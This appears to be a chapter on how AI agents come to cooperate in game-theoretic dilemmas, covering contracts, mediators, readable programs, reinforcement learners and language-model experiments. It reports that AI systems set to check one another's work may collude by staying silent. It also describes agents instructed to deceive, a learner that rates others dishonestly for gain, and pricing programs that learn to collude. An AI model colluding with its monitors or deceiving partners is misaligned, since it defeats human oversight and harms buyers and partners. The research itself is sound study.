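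An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. In the earlier dispute over territory, both sides would rather split it than fight if A got between 0.5 and 0.7. If A can commit to fighting unless it gets 0.69, B will give in, since 0.31 is slightly better for B than fighting. But B could gain in the same way by committing to fight unless it gets 0.49. If both commit at once, they have demanded 1.18 of a territory worth 1, and they fight. Better ways of making commitments could therefore start a race to commit first.

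### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that offers to choose a player's move for it. It can't punish anyone, make anyone pay, or force anyone to use it. It announces what it will do, and each player then decides whether to delegate or act alone. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators that can keep an agreement together even when groups of players might break it together.

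In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If Column acts alone, delegating gives Row the same payoff as defecting. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. Row therefore risks nothing by delegating, even if it doesn't trust Column. Neither player has any reason to prefer mutual defection, but it is still an equilibrium because a player whose partner defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects.

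The mediator needs a separate plan for when only one player delegates. A mediator that cooperated for anyone who delegated would be no more useful than a promise, because the other player could defect and get 5, leaving the delegator with 0.

Drivers who let a navigation service choose their route are a familiar example, since the service can coordinate only those who use it. The mediator needs less power than a court, but players must hand over their moves completely. If Row could see that the mediator was about to cooperate, and could take back its own move at the last moment, Row would defect and get 5.

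### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players might not need a third party to act for them. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. In *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge give the simplest useful program: "If his program is the same as mine, then I cooperate". Otherwise, it defects.

Two players who submit this program get 3 points each. If Row replaces its copy with anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The dominance argument no longer applies because Column's move now depends on what Row submits. This dependence is causal, unlike in the earlier example of a player facing its replica, where neither choice caused the other.

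Exact matching is fragile. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs will defect on each other, although they would do the same thing in every situation. Two strangers who both want to cooperate would have to agree on every character of the program in advance.

One repair is to look for proof of what the partner will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the partner's program will cooperate with it. No partner can exploit DupocBot as long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion.

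Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, so we might expect both searches to fail.

The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The programs' rules of proof are strong enough to establish this, so by the theorem they can also prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

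Another repair is for a program to run a copy of its partner's program and imitate the copy's move. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. A program can avoid this by cooperating outright with a small probability and simulating its partner the rest of the time. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others imitate it. A program that always defects would average only 1.2 points against such a program.

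Players also need some assurance about the programs they are reading. Suppose Column's program correctly identifies a program that will defect with probability q, and otherwise classifies it as cooperative. Honesty is then the better choice if q is above 1/2, the same threshold as when q was the chance that a new partner had heard about a cheat's record.

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. They also cooperated more when successful programs became more common over time. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger because some safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another's work. Two systems that should report each other's faults may collude by keeping quiet, so a designer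 might want them to know less about each other.

Readable programs can support unfair agreements too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) compares the possible outcomes to those of the folk theorem, although the players meet only once. Row could use a program to seek the same unequal split as in the earlier example, 4.2 points for Row and 1.2 for Column, and to defect against any program that didn't comply.

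### Can language models use each other's code?

Searching for proofs is rarely practical for complicated programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead proposes using language models to interpret each other's strategies approximately. A language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, but it may be wrong, so players lose the guarantee that a proof would give them.

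Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read code of this kind. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84 percent of the time. Most models did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering, and all did worse on strategies with random moves.

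These scores are well above the 50 percent needed in the earlier example. But the strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. A program written to look cooperative could be much harder to judge.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair wrote new programs ten times, and each program played ten rounds. An agent could read its opponent's last program before writing a new one, and each program received the opponent's current code as it ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped.

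All three types did best when paired with the cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the others. Agents told to deceive tried hardest to exploit their opponents, but did not earn much more than them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. Populations of cooperative agents were stable, as were populations of deceptive ones. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

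The programs used the opponent's code much less after the first attempt. The agents found that simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond only to earlier moves, worked well enough. The cooperation in this experiment is therefore mostly evidence about repeated play. A single round between programs would be a better test of whether language models can reach a program equilibrium, because the programs would have no earlier moves to respond to.

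### Trusting the enforcer

Each of these devices depends on somebody or something to enforce the agreement. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can observe every move and that the law, a deposit or concern for reputation makes the players pay what they promised. These are strong assumptions, and we can use the contract in the first table to see how much depends on them.

Suppose a court learns of a defection only with probability p. A lone defector then expects to pay 3p points, which exceeds its 2-point gain only if p is above 2/3. If the court learns of half of all defections, the payment has to be more than 4 points, and the defector has to own that much. Errors weaken the contract even more than missed defections do. If the court sometimes orders the victim to pay the defector, the contract no longer deters defection once this happens in more than one case in six.

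A deposit solves the problem of a defector who can't pay. Each player could leave 3 points with a third party, who would give a lone defector's deposit to the partner. But the third party might keep all 6 points. Suppose it charges a fee for each deal and would lose all its customers if it ever kept their deposits. With δ = 0.9, its future fees are worth nine times the fee for one deal, so it will stay honest if it charges at least 0.67 points. The players gain 4 points between them from the contract, so they would still come out ahead after paying that fee. At δ = 3/4 the fee would have to be at least 2 points, half of what they gain.

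Two strangers who will never meet again can therefore make a binding agreement if they share an enforcer that expects to stay in business. Their agreement is binding because the enforcer's own agreement with its customers is self-enforcing.

Mediators and readable programs need the same kind of support. Players who delegate to a mediator must be sure that it will do what it announced, and players who read a program must be sure that it is the one that will run in the actual game.

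### Comparing the devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using the same six language models for each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points. The study did not test program equilibrium.

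The agents played four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, each of three players can contribute 1 point to a fund that grows by half and is then split equally among them.

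With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round. In one version, agents saw their partner's recent record, and in the other they also saw the records of the agents that partner had met. With mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design and voted on the proposals, and the winning design became available. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

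Tewolde and colleagues tried every combination of models three times, which gave more than 50,000 decisions. In this table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for the separate games are their average payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
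|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, wider records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

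Without any device, the five newer models nearly always defected. Earlier studies found that models trained to reason step by step were less cooperative, but here the models without such reasoning defected too. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that any of the devices can sustain cooperation as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that future rounds are likely enough and that reputation includes the wider records. Simple strategies such as grim trigger are enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium in these games, so the proof shows only that cooperation is possible.

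The devices differed in how much they required of the agents. Once everyone had signed a good contract, cooperating was the best move whatever the others did, so agents didn't need to predict each other's behaviour. One sensible proposal was usually enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did.

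Mediation lagged behind contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random, to remain unpredictable. Selection removed this gap.

Repetition works only if someone takes a risk in the first round. It worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In the other two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected at the start, so cooperation had little chance to develop.

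Reputation was harder still, because agents had to judge a stranger from a list of past moves. They almost always defected on partners who had defected in the previous round, whatever the reason, the mistake that makes image scoring unstable. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all. Wider records, which should have helped them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, made things worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation based on the partner's record fell as future rounds became more likely, from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

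Gossip worked much better for Zhu and colleagues' agents, which could explain a refusal in words and had advice on how to use the messages. So reputation may fail with language models when they have to interpret the records themselves.

The last column of the table shows the results of a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in which models that earned more became more common. This selection removed what little cooperation there was when no device supported it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that cooperated badly, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated. This is encouraging, because it means competition can favour cooperative agents under the right rules. But Nachbar's objection to Axelrod's simulation also applies here, since the population included only six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit these rules.

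Contracts also produced some very unequal results. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude's result varied widely over the three repetitions, so its low average may be partly bad luck. Contracts could also be confusing. When Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, contracts were the only device that didn't solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen.

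The comparison also favours contracts and mediators because the experiment enforced them perfectly and for free. Payments were automatic once everyone had signed, the mediator always followed its published plan, and nobody could dispute what anyone had done. An agent in a real market would have to pay for that enforcement and might not get it. Repetition needed no enforcer, yet it reached 0.59 with a mixed group of models and 0.99 after selection.

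## Do agents that learn from reward come to cooperate?

The language models in the comparison of contracts, mediators and repetition were trained before they played each other, and their instructions explained the game. An agent can also start without training or instructions and learn how to play from its payoffs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought good results, without being told whether to cooperate.

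A common version is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total payoff it can expect from each move in each situation. After every move, it shifts that estimate a little towards the payoff it has just received plus the discounted payoff it expects from then on. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one in case another move is better. Policy-gradient methods do without the estimates and adjust the probability of each move directly.

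### Why separate learners defect

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment and ignores that the partner is learning too. In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff from defecting is 1 + p points higher than from cooperating, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates, so each update makes defection more likely on average.

Suppose two learners start by cooperating half the time, and each update lowers their probability of cooperating by a tenth of the expected gain from defecting instead. The probability falls from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.22, 0.09 and 0. Each learner's expected payoff falls from 2.25 to 1, even though each update would have raised it if the partner had not changed too.

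Repeating the game doesn't necessarily lead learners to cooperate. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied Q-learners that played many rounds together. According to the summary of this and later work in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), a learner learns to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player, but two learners playing each other often end up defecting.

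We can see why by asking when cooperation pays. Let r be the amount by which the partner's chance of cooperating is higher after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected. Cooperating now costs the learner 1 + p points. In the next round, the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a learner that cooperates and 4 to one that defects. Cooperating now is therefore worthwhile only if

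3δr > 1 + p, or 4δr > 1 + p if the learner will defect next time.

Against tit for tat, r is 1. When p is also 1, the first condition gives the familiar threshold of 2/3 for δ. But a partner that has just started learning moves more or less at random, so r is close to 0. With δ = 3/4 and p = 1/2, r would have to be above 1/2 even in the more favourable case. Both learners therefore start to defect before either has learned to reciprocate, and then have little experience of cooperation to learn from.

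Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that independent learners mostly defected even when they could follow the exact slope of their expected payoffs. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3, and δ was 0.96, far above the 1/2 required for tit for tat to sustain cooperation in that game. Over 50 training runs, the learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 for mutual defection.

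### When cooperation is a skill

In most real dilemmas, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect, whereas in the payoff table both are equally easy. To study this, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two video games in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour rather than single choices.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, but while the other player is out, the shooter has all the apples to itself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, any wolf close enough is rewarded, and each gets more if both are there.

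After 40 million steps of training, players in Gathering fired at each other most often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back quickly, they mostly left each other alone, since neither could have eaten them all. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some met before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

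To compare these games with the payoff table, Leibo and colleagues took agents that had learned to be peaceful or aggressive, paired them in every combination and averaged their scores to get R, S, T and P. Both games often turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The larger networks were better at the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. A more capable learner may therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour the extra capacity helps it to learn.

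More patient agents, which gave more weight to later rewards, unexpectedly defected more in both games. Under grim trigger, patience supports cooperation because defecting brings an immediate gain but lower rewards later. In Gathering, shooting at a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it.

The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so we shouldn't use the results to predict how modern systems will behave. The agents are now dated, but researchers still use this type of game, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a test suite built around it.

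### Counting the partner's next lesson

Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) as a way out of mutual defection. A LOLA learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how the two agents play, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take if it were an independent learner. If each agent has a single setting and the partner's step size is η, the LOLA learner moves in the direction

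∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the learner gains when the partner changes, and the last factor measures how much the learner can change the partner's next step.

In a single round of our prisoner's dilemma, this correction makes cooperation even less likely. The partner gains more by defecting when the learner is more likely to cooperate, so cooperating speeds up the partner's move towards defection. But in the repeated game, the learner can also change how it responds to the partner. By becoming more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after it defects, the learner raises r for the partner, whose updates may then turn towards cooperation.

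Foerster and colleagues trained agents that could remember only the previous round, so each learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pairs of LOLA learners played tit for tat 81 percent of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for full cooperation. When they had to estimate the update from samples of play, they played tit for tat 66 percent of the time and averaged −1.17 a round.

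Choosing how to learn is also a game. These are the average payoffs when each agent uses one of the two methods, with the row agent's first:

| | Column learns independently | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row learns independently** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever its partner uses, and both agents do best when both use LOLA. So if these were the only two methods, self-interested designers would have no dilemma. A LOLA learner takes advantage of an independent learner, but even the independent learner gets more than it would against another independent learner.

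A LOLA learner, however, needs to see its partner's internal settings and calculate second derivatives. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without this access in a game where two agents collect coloured coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they could see each other's settings, but only about 60 percent when they had to infer them from behaviour.

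It is also unclear how well LOLA resists deliberate exploitation. A more elaborate learner that assumed its partner used LOLA gained no advantage, and both learners did slightly worse. But Foerster and colleagues tested only exploiters that improve by small steps, and they expected that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

Another problem is that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape its partner without accounting for its partner doing the same. The agents can even move away from a stable outcome they have already reached. According to *LOQA* (2024), later methods dealt with this by making the two agents' assumptions consistent or by blending LOLA with a more stable rule.

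### Learning whom to deal with

Independent learners can do better if they can choose their partners, even without knowing how the others learn. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner, which could not refuse.

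With random pairing, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also learned to defect at first. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had learned to choose partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. This gave cooperators an advantage, because other agents chose them more often and some of those agents cooperated. At about 5,000 episodes, agents began to punish exploiters by defecting against them. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes and accounted for a large majority of games after 15,000.

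By then most agents were copying their partner's last move. Anastassacos and colleagues call this tit for tat, but the partner might have made that move against someone else, so the rule is closer to image scoring. It had the same flaw, since agents were less likely to choose a partner that had just punished a defector. At one stage the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because other agents punished defectors for them.

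The result depends on how often agents try random moves. Agents that experimented too little failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Those that experimented too much reached it faster but cooperated less, because every random defection hurts a cooperator. The setting was also quite favourable to cooperation. Defecting on a cooperator gained only 1 point, compared with 2 in our table, and agents that saw a single past move had only four fixed strategies to choose from.

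Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, gave learners lasting ties. Each of 50,000 agents had four neighbours on average and learned separately how to treat each one. An agent that had cooperated while its neighbour defected could also learn whether to cut the tie and look for a new neighbour. An agent's payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for exploiting a cooperator and −D for being exploited.

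When agents could change ties after every round, more than 90 percent of moves were cooperative for most values of D up to about 0.18. When they could change them only once every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply once D was above 0.15. With one change every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered, but only where D was low. In the evolutionary models of changing ties, by contrast, faster change simply helped cooperators. Weng and Lee suggest that agents with many ties can sustain cooperation if they either escape exploiters quickly or build good relationships slowly, and that the intermediate speed allows neither.

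These dilemmas are much milder than ours. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator equals the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which corresponds to D = 1. A built-in rule also made agents that mostly cooperated look for other cooperators, so some of the sorting came from the design rather than from learning.

### Not knowing friend from foe

Baker tried to produce reciprocity by changing how agents train. In each training game, agents received random shares of one another's rewards, and each had only a noisy estimate of the size of those shares. An agent that can't tell whether its partner shares its interests has to judge by what the partner does, so it learns to respond to cooperation and defection. This resembles the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a little doubt about the partner makes cooperation rational.

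Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where each got only its own payoff and knew it. Agents trained selfishly from the start always defected. Those trained with uncertain shares cooperated with each other and punished a partner that always defected. Agents trained in teams that shared rewards equally, with no uncertainty, never learned to reciprocate.

In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents could choose another or sit out. Two agents that chose each other got 2 points each. If an agent chose one that didn't choose it back, it lost 2 points and the other gained 1. If Alice leaves her partner Bob for Eve, and Eve chooses her back while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 points instead of 2 and Bob loses 2. Selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with uncertain shares of one another's rewards formed pairs that often lasted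 almost the whole game.

The same training produced less attractive teamwork in a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents. In some cases, a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths, which suggests that the other two worked together to keep it from the food. Baker describes these results as preliminary, and agents with fixed teams did better. Still, the results show that agents learning to maintain a link can also learn to exclude another agent.

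The main limitation is that Baker's agents had selfish rewards only during testing, not during training. A company can train its own agents this way, but it can't make a competitor do so, and further training on selfish rewards might undo the effect.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced a similar responsiveness by training sequence models, networks that read the record of play so far, against a wide range of other agents. The models learned to adapt to a partner during a game, with no change to their settings and no built-in theory of how the partner learns. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning with a diverse enough set of partners is a practical way to get cooperation at scale.

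This would remove LOLA's most awkward requirement, access to the partner's settings. It would also explain why independent learners fail to cooperate when they train only with each other. Two agents that quickly settle on defection never meet partners that reciprocate, which could teach them that cooperation earns more reward.

### Learning to earn a good name

Cooperation based on reputation is harder to learn from reward than direct reciprocity. If Ann helps Bob, her reward may come much later, from Cara, and only because of what Bob said about her. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that when earlier researchers gave Q-learners public reputations, cooperation did not develop unless the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

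Lin and colleagues' method traces this chain explicitly. The learner observes what other agents do and report, builds a model of each, and calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect their opinions of it and, in turn, the help it receives. Lin and colleagues tested the method in a donation game where agents could give any amount up to a maximum and recipients then posted a rating of the donor.

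In the main test, the learner played with an agent that always defected and another that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner had to decide both whom to help and how to rate them, and it earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have brought. Four standard learning methods did badly because they settled on giving everyone the same amount. When no pair played the same roles together twice, so that rewards could come only through reputation, the learner's score fell to 79 percent. It still chose carefully whom to help but rated every donor the same.

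The learner rated others to increase its own payoff. Praising the conditional cooperator made that agent more generous, so honesty mattered to the learner only when it raised that payoff. In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, the learner also found ways to exploit partners in good standing and earn the temptation payoff of 5, even though those partners followed stern judging.

Only one agent was learning in these tests, and the others followed fixed rules about whom to help. The results show that a self-interested newcomer can learn to get along in a community with a working reputation system. Whether a whole population of such learners could create such a system is still open.

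### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The best-known case of independent learners cooperating without such help is an unwelcome one, collusion on prices. In the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market where each program could see the previous round's prices. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, yet they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level.

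The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This gave each seller a reason to keep its price up, just as tit for tat gives the other player a reason to cooperate.

These programs learned to cooperate where other pairs of Q-learners had failed, probably because they had many prices to choose from and reduced their random experiments very slowly, over hundreds of thousands of rounds. That gave each program time to learn that the other's price depended on its own.

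Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. A company can't afford to set prices almost at random for that long, and its costs, customers and competitors would change in the meantime. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined the algorithm in a 2022 paper, *Artificial Collusion*, and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A faster method, or one trained in a simulation before the company used it, would weaken the objection about time, but it would still have to handle rivals that use different software.

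Some evidence from real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had, as we would expect if the software had softened competition. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, and they could not see how it worked. Margins might also rise if the software simply matched every price cut at once, which would discourage rivals from cutting prices but require no learning. The experiments show that learned collusion is possible, and the petrol study shows that pricing software may raise prices, but neither shows that programs in real markets have taught themselves to collude.

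The cause makes little difference to buyers. Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are two sellers' profits, and defecting means charging a low price. If both sellers switch from low prices to high ones, their joint profit rises from 2 to 6. The extra 4 points come from buyers, who lose even more if some of them stop buying. Competition authorities try to prevent or break up this collusion by the same means that would wreck a useful partnership. For instance, a seller that can offer secret discounts can defect without its rival noticing, which makes high prices harder to sustain.

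## How do language models play the prisoner's dilemma?

Researchers test a language model by describing the game to it in words and asking for a move. Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with no information about the game and learns from its payoffs, a language model has almost certainly been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and it usually doesn't change during play.

### How a test works

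*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a typical set-up, which follows earlier work by Akata and colleagues. The prompt gives the rules, including every payoff and the number of rounds, then lists all the earlier moves and asks for the next one. The moves have neutral labels, such as Option J and Option F, because "cooperate" and "defect" might sway the model. The labels and the order of the options vary at random, so that a preference for J isn't mistaken for cooperation. After each reply, a program adds both players' moves to the history and asks again.

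Researchers also have to decide whether to give the model a goal. Some prompts tell it to maximise its own points, but the sample prompt in Affonso's paper gives only the rules, so the model has to work out what the points are worth. This matters because a model whose goal gives enough weight to its partner's points isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. When a model cooperates without being given a goal, it may be acting generously, trying to get cooperation in return, or doing what it infers the researcher wants.

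Small changes of wording can have very large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of the same model play ten rounds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both copies received a persona, a description of the kind of player they should be. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 percent of the time when the persona was in a plain format and 23 percent when it was in a more descriptive one. Ye and colleagues also changed how the prompt presented the game, for instance in moral terms, and how it set out the history. These are the largest differences they found, in percentage points:

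| Model | Format of persona | Framing of game | Layout of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

With 30 games for each version, chance could explain the differences for Gemini in the last two columns, but not the differences in the first column. A fuller description may suggest things that a plain one doesn't, but the researchers meant the two versions to describe the same player.

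Part of the persona's effect comes from the partner. Against four fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and constant defection, changing the persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. When two copies play each other, each responds to the other's moves, so a slightly less cooperative opening can lead to retaliation and then lasting defection. DeepSeek was an exception, since its cooperation varied less against a copy of itself than against the fixed strategies.

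### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma (one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0) and three games about paying into a common fund. Other games tested coordination, trust, bargaining and bidding.

The models had similar success rates at coordination, from 62 to 85 percent, but their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that the models learn similar logic from similar texts, while each company trains its models differently in how to treat others. That would explain the pattern, but the study compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of their training.

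Cooperation also changed a great deal between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent of moves in GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 29 percent in 2.5 and 57 percent in 3.

These trends don't extend to every model. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 percent, down from 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso calls a model's developer the best predictor of its cooperation, but this holds mostly for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fell between 69 and 72 percent. Rates varied widely among OpenAI's models, from 1.5 to 54 percent, and among Google's, from 8 to 57 percent.

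The rates also pool games that are not equally good measures of cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 7 points, while the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, but their cooperation rate would be only 50 percent.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness

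An average rate hides whether a model cooperates with everyone or only with those who cooperate. Affonso therefore also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. These are some of the results, in percent, together with cooperation in the last two of ten rounds:

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
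|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

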